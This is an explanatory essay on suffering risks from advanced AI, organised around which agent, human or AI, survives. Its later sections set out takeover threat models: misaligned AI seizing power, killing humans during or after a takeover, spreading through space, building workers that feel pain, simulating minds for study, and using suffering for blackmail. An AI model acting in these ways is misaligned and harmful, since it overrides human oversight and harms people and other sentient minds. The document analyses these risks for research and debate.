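# Astronomical suffering from advanced AI as a risk that depends on survival rather than extinction

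## What counts as extinction, existential catastrophe and astronomical suffering

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of a future with severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than all the suffering on Earth so far. The essayist Brian Tomasik more or less coined the term in 2013, and a small literature on such risks developed in the 2010s, often in connection with advanced artificial intelligence. It covers how likely such futures are, who would have to be alive to bring them about, and how much they matter compared with human extinction.

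Extinction has received most of the attention. Advanced AI is usually described as either killing everyone or helping to build a flourishing civilisation that lasts for ages. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor argue that humans can survive and still live in a terrible world, or rule over one, and that different kinds of human extinction can leave very different amounts of suffering behind. An asteroid that sterilised the planet would end all suffering on it, whereas a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers or humanity would endorse, might kill everyone, then spread through the galaxy and create enormous numbers of minds that suffer.

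### Bostrom's definition and his grid

The older concept is existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Existential Risks* (2002) as the risk of an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The first half of the definition covers extinction, and the second covers futures in which people survive but their prospects are permanently damaged, for example because civilisation never recovers from a collapse or a world government freezes progress. One of Bostrom's examples is an upload (a human mind copied onto a computer) that makes itself vastly more intelligent than everyone else and remakes the world to suit its own preferences. He wrote that, in the worst case, such a world would be "worse than worthless".

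Bostrom classified risks on a grid by scope, the number of people at risk, and intensity, how badly the disaster would affect each of them. In the 2002 version, a stolen car is personal and endurable, and a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable, and existential risks are global and terminal.

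*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this grid puts planet-wide mass suffering in the milder column so long as humanity survives it. That is true only of suffering from which humanity could recover. Bostrom uses "terminal" for more than death. His examples include a lifetime prison sentence and the permanent enslavement of a people, so a worldwide tyranny with no end would belong in the terminal column. He calls a horror "endurable" if humanity could recover from it, as with a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, and he adds that the word does not mean "acceptable".

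Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* expanded the grid. Scope now ran up to "pan-generational", meaning all or almost all future generations, and severity ran from "imperceptible" (the loss of one hair) to "crushing", which replaced "terminal". Beyond these, the chart has bracketed labels for "cosmic" scope and "hellish" severity, with no entries under either. In a note, Bostrom explains that a disaster of cosmic scope would also prevent intelligent or self-aware beings from arising anywhere that events on Earth could affect, and that hellish severity covers states that some theories of value rank far below death, such as horrible incurable diseases. He does not explore either possibility further.

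The omission makes sense because Bostrom measures a catastrophe by how much value it would prevent, and extinction prevents nearly all of it. He does have a class for futures that go badly after humanity reaches technological maturity. He calls them "flawed realisations", meaning futures that achieve only a small part of the value that was possible. A future whose total value is below zero also fits in that class, alongside futures that are merely disappointing.

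"Extinction" has several meanings. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, so humanity would not go extinct merely because our descendants were no longer *Homo sapiens*. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves similarly argues that replacement by another species or by AI need not be a catastrophe, provided that the successors are intelligent and sentient, that is, able to have experiences that are good or bad for them. If existential catastrophe is defined in terms of extinction, she thinks the best definition is the premature end of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life ("premature" because the heat death of the universe will eventually end all life).

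For questions about suffering, it is more useful to define extinction in the plainer sense, as the death of all humans, whether or not an AI survives them. This definition separates two questions that the broader senses combine, namely whether there are still people and whether there is still some powerful agent, human or machine, able to create or control vast numbers of minds. The answers can differ, and the possible outcomes range from a lifeless Earth to a galaxy under human rule, with AI in sole charge as one of the cases in between.

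### Two definitions of a suffering risk

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, add examples to the column Bostrom left blank. Their example in the personal row, next to death, is extended torture followed by death. In the global row, next to extinction, it is a "global hellscape".

Sotala and Gloor begin their case for the column with individuals. Most people accept that some fates are worse than death. In one survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses, a majority rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. Sotala and Gloor concede that such answers are predictions about conditions the patients may never have experienced, and they give more weight to people who choose voluntary euthanasia where it is legal. A patient can judge whether her own life is worth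 continuing, but a civilisation contains many lives, some good and some dreadful, so comparing it with extinction requires a way of adding them up.

Their definition of a suffering risk requires severe suffering, and vastly more of it than Earth has seen in its whole past. Writers on the far future consider populations large enough for this to happen. Bostrom's 2013 article uses an estimate that computers powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and it assumes that a human brain performs about 10^17. On these figures, the computers could run 10^25 human-like minds at once, more than a quadrillion times the number of people alive today. No one has built anything like this, and perhaps no one ever will. But if a civilisation did reach that size, a tiny fraction of its members living in misery would be enough to pass the threshold.

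The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group that published Althaus and Gloor's essay, uses a different benchmark. It defines a suffering risk as the risk of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. It counts only suffering that somebody's actions could affect, since there may be a great deal that nobody can influence.

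The change from a historical yardstick to a forecast matters more than it may seem. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one already expects the future to contain a thousand times as much suffering as Earth's whole past. An event that added ten Earth-histories' worth would clear the historical bar and yet raise the expected total by only one per cent, which is hard to call significant. Now suppose that one expects humanity to stay on Earth and to abolish nearly all suffering within a century. An event that brought back half an Earth-history's worth would fail the historical test, and it would dwarf everything else in the forecast. (Whether it would also be "cosmic" is another matter.)

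The historical benchmark is fixed, so people with opposite views of the future can agree on what the term means, but in a civilisation that spans galaxies almost any lapse would qualify. The forecast benchmark picks out the events that would make a real difference, but what counts as a suffering risk then depends on who is forecasting. Below, "suffering risk" has the historical sense unless otherwise noted.

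### Three kinds of suffering outcome

Sotala and Gloor also distinguish three kinds of outcome, using a deliberately crude sum. A predominantly happy life counts +1, a life that never begins counts 0, and a predominantly unhappy life counts −1. If unhappy lives outnumber happy ones, the total is negative, and by this measure the world is worse than an empty one.

In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, a fraction of the population suffers terribly at some time, and the population is so large that this fraction's suffering exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. Total welfare need not be negative. In a *net suffering outcome*, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some time. In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones among everybody who will ever live, so later improvements never make up the difference.

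The populations in the table are invented. Each unit stands for a group so large that its misery alone would exceed all the suffering in Earth's past. Nobody lives in both eras.

| Invented future | First era (unhappy / happy) | Second era (unhappy / happy) | Sum over all lives | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 / 99 | 1 / 99 | 198 − 2 = +196 | Astronomical |
| B | 60 / 40 | 10 / 190 | 230 − 70 = +160 | Astronomical and net |
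| C | 60 / 40 | 110 / 90 | 130 − 170 = −40 | Astronomical, net and pan-generational |

Future B is dreadful for the people of the first era, but on this arithmetic the second era more than compensates. That result assumes that something can compensate the first group for what happened to it, and suffering-focused authors and classical utilitarians disagree on this moral question.

The kinds in the table are not quite nested. A single planet on which six billion of ten billion people lived mostly unhappy lives for one generation would be a net suffering outcome but not an astronomical one. The second and third kinds can also differ when happy and unhappy people live for different lengths of time. Suppose a population always has 60 happy members and 40 unhappy ones, and the happy live for 100 years and the unhappy for 10. The unhappy are never a majority, but over a century there are 60 happy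 lives and 400 unhappy ones, so the sum over all lives is negative. Counting years instead of lives makes the balance positive, with 6,000 happy years to 4,000 unhappy. The sum also scores a mildly unhappy life and a life of torture the same, at −1, and Sotala and Gloor present it as a simplification.

### Are suffering risks existential risks?

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), the text of a talk, Max Daniel introduces suffering risks as the worst kind of existential risk, because he defines them as having the largest scope and the greatest severity on Bostrom's grid. He then allows an exception. If the universe were one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard this as the full potential of Earth-originating life. On that view, nothing would have curtailed that potential, so the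 suffering risk would not be an existential risk.

Sotala gave much the same answer in *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview. If humanity's potential is a civilisation in which nobody ever needs to suffer, then every suffering risk threatens it. On a looser reading, outcomes with more suffering than happiness still count as threats, since a world of mostly unhappy people can hardly fulfil humanity's potential. But one galaxy of people in terrible pain beside 500 galaxies of happy ones might not count.

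The clearest case of a suffering risk that is not an existential risk comes from "Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering", a 2016 Center on Long-Term Risk essay by Althaus and Gloor. It describes an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. By the figure above, one star could support the unhappy beings, while the happy ones would need ten billion stars. If one unhappy life cancels one happy life, the event reduces the value of the future by one part in ten billion, which is not a drastic loss of potential. Althaus and Gloor note that some potential is still lost in a weak sense, because the 10^25 could have been happy too. The example fits the historical benchmark better than it fits their own, under which it qualifies only if the future would otherwise hold little suffering. Someone who already expected 10^30 unhappy beings would have to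 regard another 10^25 as negligible.

Greaves proposes a test that assumes premature extinction would be enormously bad and counts any event that is nearly as bad, or worse, as an existential catastrophe. For someone who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, the 10^25 case falls far short of that threshold. A pan-generational net outcome meets it easily, because a future with a total below zero is worse than losing all the future's value through extinction. Greaves acknowledges that the test is of no use to people who doubt that extinction is very bad, including those who give strong priority to reducing suffering. They would need a different standard, and by theirs the misery of 10^25 beings might well be among the worst catastrophes. The dispute over classification is therefore mostly about what "potential" means, which depends on one's values.

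An existential catastrophe can also involve no suffering. Bostrom describes a future in which machines without consciousness replace biological intelligence. That world is rich and capable, but nobody is there to enjoy the wealth or to suffer. He also grants that an existential catastrophe could be good if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen.

Althaus and Gloor observed in 2016 that many treated "existential risk" as another name for extinction risk. They cited the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, whose mission statement referred to "human extinction-level risks". The confusion matters because work against existential risk in Bostrom's sense includes preventing a permanent global hellscape, whereas work against extinction may only help people survive, even if they then live in one.

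### Probability, given survival

How much a risk matters depends on more than its severity and scope. Daniel warns that preventing suffering risks is not necessarily the best thing to do just because they are the worst risks, since they might be too unlikely or too hard to influence. Their probability also depends on what happens first, above all on whether some powerful agent survives.

The conditional probability of one event given another is the probability of the first, assuming the second happens. If it rains on 20 days out of 100 and your bus is late on 10 of those 20, the probability of a late bus given rain is one half, regardless of how often the bus is late on dry days.

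Daniel relies on the same idea when he compares ways of protecting the future. Disaster shelters, or measures against a pandemic that would kill everyone, may make human survival more likely. He says that, to a first approximation, they do not change how the future goes *given* that humans survive.

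## Who or what has to survive for astronomical suffering to occur

Daniel's comparison concerns how the future goes if humans survive. Suffering risks call for a wider condition, because most routes to astronomical suffering require a powerful agent, human or not, to persist. "Conditional on survival" is therefore ambiguous unless one says who survives.

The two readings can give different answers. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. In 10, everyone dies and no powerful agent remains; in 30, an AI kills everyone and survives; and in 60, humans survive with advanced technology. Astronomical suffering occurs in 3 of the 30 AI futures and 3 of the 60 human ones. Its probability is then 3 in 60, or 5 per cent, if humans survive; 6 in 90, or nearly 7 per cent, if some powerful agent survives; and 3 in 40, or 7.5 per cent, if humans die out. In this example, astronomical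 suffering is more likely if humans die out than if they survive, but other numbers could reverse that.

Power matters because it can include the ability to create vast numbers of new individuals, which the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2025) identifies as a basic risk factor in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*. If the number of individuals were fixed, he argues, their lives could be horrible and perhaps very long, but there would be far less severe misery than if someone could keep adding to them. He treats extinction as a separate, "purported" risk, a word he uses especially where he doubts that something really is a disaster. That doubt is about value, but the factual question of who or what goes extinct comes first. If only humans die out, the ability to create minds on a vast scale may pass to a machine, whereas if machines die out too, that ability is lost.

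### Extinction and suffering in one table

*Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a wiki entry by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish on the Alignment Forum, sorts existential risks by whether humans die out and whether there is immense suffering, and gives one example of each combination. The Alignment Forum is a website for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

| | Humans go extinct | Humans do not go extinct |
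|---|---|---|
| **Suffering risk** | Misaligned AGI wipes out humans, then simulates many suffering alien civilisations | Misaligned AGI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering |
| **No suffering risk** | Misaligned AGI wipes out humans | Misaligned AGI keeps humans as "pets", limiting their growth without immense suffering |

The simulated aliens never lived on Earth and exist only because the AI created them. Human extinction is complete in this example, but it protects only the humans who would otherwise have been among the victims.

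The other examples are difficult to classify. An AI that literally filled the universe with severe suffering would leave little room for surviving humans, unless they were among those suffering. "Misaligned AGI wipes out humans" describes only the start of a future, so whether it belongs in the row without astronomical suffering depends on what the AI does over the next few billion years.

A misaligned AI is also the agent in all four examples. None of them covers suffering caused by human rulers or a future in which humans and AI systems both disappear, so those futures need separate categories.

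### Incidental, agential and natural risks

In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni divides suffering into three types by how it arises, following a 2018 proposal by Tobias Baumann, a writer on suffering risks. *Incidental* suffering is an unintended consequence of pursuing some large-scale goal. *Agential* suffering is harm that an intelligent being with great resources causes on purpose. *Natural* suffering comes from processes that run without any agent's intervention.

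DiGiovanni's examples of incidental risks include exploiting minds to do the computing for an interstellar civilisation and simulating evolution in fine detail. Factory farming is the closest present-day parallel, because the animals' suffering is a by-product of producing meat. The number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from about 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. Agential risks include a vengeful or malevolent ruler gaining control of powerful technology, or an AI deliberately creating suffering.

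One way to tell the kinds of risk apart is to imagine the future without the agent. The suffering caused by a farmer or a tyrant would not occur, but animals in a forest would still starve, fall ill and eat one another. Wild-animal suffering is the standard example of a natural risk, the one kind that does not require a powerful agent to persist.

The boundary is less clear when an agent starts a natural process. DiGiovanni counts spreading wildlife through the universe, without regard for the animals' suffering, as incidental. Animals would starve on a distant planet as naturally as they do on Earth, but none would starve there if nobody had brought them.

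### Suffering by omission

DiGiovanni's own example of a natural risk involves a civilisation that fails to reduce suffering it did not cause but could relieve. He suggests that future people might not prioritise reducing unnecessary suffering, for reasons like those that allow wild-animal suffering to persist today. Suffering can also go unprevented because no one is left to prevent it. Human extinction can therefore be bad even in the view of someone who cares only about suffering, if the people who died out would have relieved some of the suffering that continues.

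Suffering on Earth alone would probably not meet the historical definition of a suffering risk, which requires vastly more suffering than has occurred so far. Animals have existed for roughly 600 million years, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable for them within about another billion. If they suffered at a steady rate throughout, the remaining time would add an enormous amount of suffering, but less than twice as much as there has been already.

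Natural suffering would almost certainly have to occur on many other planets to pass that threshold, and nobody knows whether any of them have animals. If some do, our extinction would be a loss for those animals only if we would otherwise have helped them. If we survived and reached their planets but ignored them, they would suffer as much as if we had gone extinct. If we took wildlife to new planets, we would add to the total suffering.

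Suffering by omission can also qualify under the Center on Long-Term Risk's forecast benchmark if there is enough of it. It can qualify because people alive now can affect it by preventing the extinction, even though nobody would be left to act afterwards.

### The five outcomes

Two questions are enough to sort the possible futures. Are any humans alive? And which powerful agent, if any, persists?

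| | No powerful agent | AI is the powerful agent | Humans are the powerful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All humans dead** | No powerful agent left | AI alone | Impossible |
| **Humans alive** | Humans alive with advanced technology permanently lost | Humans under AI | Humans in charge |

*No powerful agent left.* An asteroid that sterilised the planet would lead here, as would a pandemic that killed every human and left no AI able to run without us. So would an AI that killed everyone and then could not keep its own power stations working. Incidental and agential suffering on an astronomical scale are both impossible, because there is nobody to cause them. Natural suffering may continue on Earth, or elsewhere if there is life elsewhere. (Whether another species or an alien civilisation might later take our place is a separate question.)

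If AI survives and humans do not, all three kinds of suffering remain possible, but none of the victims is human. They might be minds that the AI creates to do its work, simulated creatures, or animals that it leaves alone. DiGiovanni gives a reason to expect such a future to last. An AI judges its plans by its current goals, so it will tend to make sure that its successors share them. The first AI that can both defeat its rivals and fix its goals in place could begin what he calls a persistent state, a condition of the world that lasts a very long time.

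*Humans under AI.* Everything that could happen with AI alone could also happen here, and humans could be among the victims. Humans kept as pets might be quite comfortable, but they might not be under a crueller AI or one with strange ideas about what people want. Even a small captive population could suffer for an extraordinarily long time, which partly offsets the limit on numbers that Knutsson describes.

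*Humans in charge.* All three kinds are possible again. DiGiovanni thinks that solving the alignment problem, getting AI systems to do what people intend, is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing suffering risks. Humans who control a powerful and obedient AI could still use it cruelly or carelessly. Human rule has tended to be temporary, though. Michelle Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, points out that dictatorships have often fallen because the dictator died naturally, and that advanced AI might remove this limit by making the dictator immortal, perhaps as an upload.

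*Humans alive with advanced technology permanently lost.* People might farm or hunt for as long as Earth stays habitable, and they could suffer terribly from famine, disease and each other. But no one could create vast numbers of new minds, and only natural suffering could plausibly reach an astronomical scale. The loss has to be permanent because if the survivors' descendants rebuilt industry and learned to make AI, any of the other outcomes could follow.

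Some futures fall between the outcomes. Humans and AI systems might share power, or uploaded people might rule. Whether rule by uploads counts as humans being in charge depends on whether an upload is human. The outcomes also describe what persists, so a period of human rule could still end with AI alone.

### Would an AI that took over kill everyone?

Much of the argument about AI risk concerns whether AI would survive alone or humans would survive under AI. The argument predates current AI systems, but in 2025 and 2026 several people assigned probabilities to these outcomes.

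Nate Soares gives the basic case for extinction in *But why would the AI kill us?* He assumes an AI that is completely indifferent to humans and could better reach its goals with more resources. Such an AI would burn the biosphere for energy, because this would yield more energy than the extraction used. If it built structures around the Sun to collect the light, Earth would freeze. Humans who had built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) might also build another that could become a rival, and killing everyone would be easier than keeping watch on them.

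Replying under the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing humans would increase the AI's resources by only a trillionth to a billionth, so even a very slight preference for our survival would be enough to save us. He noted that humanity would spend more than a trillionth of its resources (about 100 dollars a year) on all sorts of goals, including respect for gods that hardly anyone believes in. Soares answered that his essay was about a wholly indifferent AI, and that whether an AI would care a little was a separate question. He thought making it do so was almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

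In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die in expectation and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

Greenblatt's calculation begins with industrial expansion, in which AI-run factories and mines might boil the oceans or take the planet apart. Moving humans into shelters first would probably delay the AI by less than a month and lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to do this, either because it cares slightly about humans or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward it. He gives about a 20 per cent chance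 that a small motive is not enough, because the AI might be too impatient to wait, might be racing other AIs, or might never get round to saving us. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a roughly 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and suffices. He then allows for much stronger motives, and for AIs that do not want fast expansion, and ends with a 15 per cent chance that expansion kills everyone.

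He adds about 4 points to this for AIs that actively want humans dead or drastically altered, and about 5 for killing during the takeover, for a total of roughly 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about a third of people to die.

Greenblatt counts a person as dead if an AI rewires her brain without her consent so that she becomes someone very different, or uploads her in a way that she would reject on reflection. A rewired person can still suffer. If "extinction" means that all humans have literally died, part of his 25 per cent could therefore cover humans living under AI rather than extinction.

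### The disagreement about slight kindness

Yudkowsky and Soares think these survival scenarios are a distraction. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. Their main reason, given in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, is that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target.

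Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to human conservationists. People who want to preserve nature might still, given the power, remove the larvae that eat other animals alive. Likewise, an AI with some preference for preserving humans would have other preferences too, and would probably alter us to suit them. It might grant every wish anyone makes, so that humanity dies the first time someone wishes for that. It might build a small world that satisfies our spite as well as our love, and is therefore full of pain and cruelty. Or it might digitise everyone and leave them in a simulation, where the first person to master the environment becomes a dictator until the stars die out. Yudkowsky and Soares say these are examples, not predictions, since they do not expect events to get that far.

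A more technical objection in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is that an AI that slightly preferred a living Earth to a dead one might still prefer another galaxy of whatever it valued most. Even a billionth of the reachable universe may be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. A slight preference need not lead the AI to set aside a proportional share of resources, just as someone who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents buys only peaches rather than spending one per cent of her fruit budget on apples.

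Greenblatt answered that he meant a kind of caring in which an agent will give up a small fraction of its resources, however large they become. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics replied that this is a quirk of human minds and that there is little reason to expect it in a superintelligence. They disagree about whether an AI's concern for us would grow with its resources. No one can test this on a superintelligence now, and today's AI systems offer at best indirect evidence.

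A reader of Greenblatt's notes on the Redwood site accepted the form of his argument but put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The reader thought an AI that inherited something about humans from its training would most likely simulate crude imitations of people who praised it around the clock. Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic during the discussion and put the chance that an AI would intrinsically care enough at about 35 per cent. He still gave a chance of about 75 per cent that trade would provide the incentive, if the AI cared about such trade and nobody offered more for something else. He also raised to 35 per cent his estimate of the chance that rapid industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity, or do something equally bad to them.

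### Killing during the takeover

A kind AI might still kill people to win. Christiano thought that war between powerful AI systems was the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover, because an advantage of a few days could decide the war for one side even if it made almost no difference to AI systems as a whole. Weaker AIs might also kill people because they had no other way to make sure humans weren't a threat. One of Greenblatt's commenters argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and that an engineered virus would make its plans much simpler.

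Greenblatt gives some weight to the history of coups, which usually kill only a small part of the population. Commenters objected that coup leaders want people to rule over, whereas an AI would not need any. He replied that killing large numbers of people early would provoke a stronger response, and that an AI able to gather power gradually might gain little from such killing.

In a 2026 reply, John Clark Levin argues that a rogue AI would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. People who saw the oceans beginning to boil would fight back, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them. Defences such as hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise sharply. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly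 weigh galaxies against human lives, because current systems behave erratically when they defy people.

Levin assigns a 29 per cent probability to extinction or the survival of a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, 8 per cent to the death of between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and 63 per cent to fewer deaths. These figures cover all futures with superintelligence, including those without a takeover. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die. His estimate of the number of deaths is much closer to that of Yudkowsky and Soares, but his 29 per cent category combines futures in which only AI survives with futures in which a few humans live under AI control. An analysis of suffering needs to separate the two, because humans kept in a zoo can be mistreated.

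The philosopher William MacAskill, commenting on Hutchinson's post, puts the chance that humanity survives past 2100 if AI disempowers it at over 50 per cent, and perhaps at 80 per cent or more. He says that sustaining all of present civilisation would take about one part in 10 trillion of the resources of the solar system alone. Tristan Katz replied that there are quite compelling arguments that disempowerment would most likely lead to extinction. Another commenter, Linch, mostly agreed with MacAskill but, like Levin, thought a death rate below 5 per cent or above 95 per cent was more plausible than one near 35 per cent.

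### What each position implies for suffering

Yudkowsky and Soares think that by far the most likely result of a takeover is that AI survives without humans. Greenblatt's first estimate makes humans surviving under AI control about three times as likely as AI surviving alone, and MacAskill's upper figure makes it four times as likely. Levin gives a higher probability than either of them to AI surviving alone, and to a small, helpless group of humans surviving.

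None of them is likely to leave the world without a powerful agent, because the AI that killed us would remain. MacAskill says that in essentially all futures where AI disempowers humanity, AI still spreads to the stars. He puts the chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever doing so below 1 per cent. That figure partly relies on another intelligent species evolving if humans die out. Another commenter asked whether he had allowed for mirror life, synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules, or for new technologies that make it easier to destroy the world.

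Surveys often fail to distinguish extinction from disempowerment. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a December 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out this problem in an earlier survey. In its own poll, respondents choose the mildest outcome they would still call doom, and the options include an AI that keeps about a thousand humans alive in a space station forever. *Levels of Doom* argues that objections to extinction in this debate tend to miss the point unless they are also objections to disempowerment.

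For astronomical suffering, who controls the resources matters more than whether the AI spares us. People who expect humans to survive think so largely because keeping us alive would take so few resources. An AI that sets aside a billionth of its resources for us still directs nearly all the rest, and nearly all the minds that will ever exist may depend on what it does with them. But the motive that leads it to spare humans could also affect how it treats other minds, in which case our survival would be a hopeful sign for them.

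An AI's motive for keeping some humans alive also affects how they fare. MacAskill's list of possible motives includes intrinsic concern, nostalgia, promises made to human allies and wanting to experiment on humans for science. Greenblatt mentions an AI that harms people as a threat against someone who cares about them, and expects this would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

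## Suffering created by agents that are indifferent to it

An AI could cause incidental suffering without being cruel. Althaus and Gloor argue that an AI with no concern for suffering would create suffering minds if doing so helped its goals even slightly. Almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more resources, so such an AI would probably also spread through space to get them.

Sotala and Gloor describe three ways that agents indifferent to suffering could create it. An AI might build workers that feel pain, or simulate sentient beings to study them. Competition might also push everyone into using whichever minds are most productive, regardless of how those minds feel. None of these is possible if no powerful agent is left, or if humans survive but permanently lose advanced technology.

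### Workers that feel pain

A subroutine is a set of instructions that does one job within a larger computer program. In *What Are Suffering Subroutines?*, on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik uses "suffering subroutines" for parts of a larger system that one might regard as suffering to some degree, especially parts too simple to speak up for themselves. Besides software, these could include a robot in an AI's mine, and he thinks a farmed silkworm is closer to the typical case than a wealthy human is.

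Sotala and Gloor begin with how pain steers animals. A burnt animal pulls away and avoids the fire next time, and evolution's reliance on pain suggests that it might be the simplest way to control behaviour. A single superintelligence that controlled the world and had some large goal would need robots to mine and build, and software agents to plan. If pain were the most efficient way to make these workers do what it wanted, the superintelligence would have a reason to build them so that they felt it. Humans might hesitate because we have evolved to empathise with one another, but an AI with no equals might have no need for empathy.

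The workers might get little happiness to make up for the pain. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's 1998 hypothesis that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as when fear makes us want to escape. Positive emotions such as joy, she proposed, encourage play and exploration, which build skills, strength and friendships. An AI that wanted obedient workers could use the specific responses but might have no use for workers who built up such resources of their own, so it might create workers that felt fear and disgust and hardly any joy. However, Fredrickson's hypothesis concerns humans, and an AI designing a mind from scratch might not need emotions for either purpose.

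An AI with almost any goal could create suffering. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, considers a paperclip maximiser, the standard example of an AI with a pointless goal. It might reduce some suffering by destroying any wild animals on the planets it turned into paperclips, but Tomasik argues that it would still need many intelligent robots to run its mines, factories and power supply, as well as scientists and engineers to design them, and some of these might be sentient. He also doubts that an AI without general intelligence could drive humans extinct. An AI that could kill us all could therefore also run a large workforce, so human extinction gives no protection against suffering subroutines.

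Human survival would not rule out such suffering either. An AI that cared only about humans, or about minds sufficiently like ours, could treat us well and ignore the suffering of its robots. Sotala and Gloor also consider an AI whose goal is to maximise happiness minus suffering. Bostrom has estimated that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10^14 potential lives. At that rate, taking ten years to design colonising robots that feel no pain would lose about 3 × 10^22 potential lives. An AI that took the estimate literally might build robots that suffer rather than wait for the painless ones it would prefer.

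Tomasik suggests that suffering subroutines could exist even in paradise. A brain contains many impulses that compete to control behavior, and perhaps the losing ones suffer in some rudimentary way while the person is perfectly happy. On that view, a utopia of simulated humans might contain more suffering subroutines than galaxies of paperclip factories, because human brains have more sophisticated parts. He is undecided about how much such simple processes matter morally.

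The AI could prevent all this suffering by giving weight to the suffering of every kind of mind, or by steering workers painlessly if that used no more resources than pain. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds motivated by "gradients of bliss", which would always feel good and would act to feel even better. Reinforcement learning, a simple model in which an agent learns to choose actions that bring it high numerical rewards, gives this idea some support. Suppose the agent discounts the future, multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Adding a constant *c* to every reward adds *c* + *c*γ + *c*γ² + …, or *c*/(1 − γ), to the value of every course of action. The agent still ranks its options in the same order, so rewards of −1, 0 and 1 produce the same behaviour as rewards of 9, 10 and 11.

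The result assumes that the agent's run never ends. An agent that can stop early may prefer to do so if it expects only negative rewards. Otherwise, the calculation suggests that punishment is no better than reward at steering behaviour. Tomasik argues from a similar point that we cannot tell pleasure from pain by the sign of a reward.

However, if constant bliss used more energy than a neutral mood, an indifferent designer would have a reason to keep workers near neutral and use mild rewards and punishments. In *Why Organisms Feel Both Suffering and Happiness*, Tomasik says he is still very confused about whether artificial minds could run on gradients of bliss alone. Even if they could, he doubts that our robot descendants would be altruistic enough to build them that way.

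### Simulating minds in order to study them

Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for wrongs done to sentient beings inside a computer. In the example Sotala and Gloor take from him, an AI simulates humans in enough detail to make them conscious, puts them in various situations to study their psychology or societies, and then destroys them.

An AI might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth to help locate the "Great Filter", the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes it so rare for lifeless matter to develop into a civilisation that spreads through space. Knowing this would help the AI judge whether to expect rivals. A faithful simulation would repeat the hunger, disease and predation that animals have suffered here. A single re-run would contain only about as much suffering as Earth's past, so it would not meet the historical definition of a suffering risk, but a million re-runs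 would.

Pain in a worker would be a tool for controlling behaviour, while pain in a simulation might be part of what the AI was studying, and leaving it out could spoil the result. Tomasik imagines an AI at war that simulates many possible battles in detail because rough models would mislead it. He also imagines scientists exploring organisms that might have evolved but never did.

An AI might predict how people will behave without simulating them in enough detail to create anyone who feels anything, just as engineers can predict how a bridge will bear a load without modelling every atom. It might also run out of things to learn from simulations. If ten thousand simulated evolutions had already shown how often intelligence appears, ten thousand more would add little. But an indifferent AI with spare computing power would lose little by running them.

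One agent is enough for this, and it need not be human. An AI that had killed everyone could no longer study people by watching them, so it might have more reason to simulate them. Where humans lived under its control, it could simulate other people or other species as well. Humans in charge might run simulations too, and Tomasik suggests that they might simulate nature for its beauty, animals for experiments, or pets. He thinks that our descendants' simulations would be more likely than those of a random alien civilisation to contain sentient beings, because we would tend to simulate minds like our own. To stop this, whoever ran the simulations would have to care about the beings inside them, or enforce rules on those who did not. (An AI might also mistreat simulated minds to blackmail someone who cared about them, which would be a deliberate use of suffering.)

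### Competition between owners of digital minds

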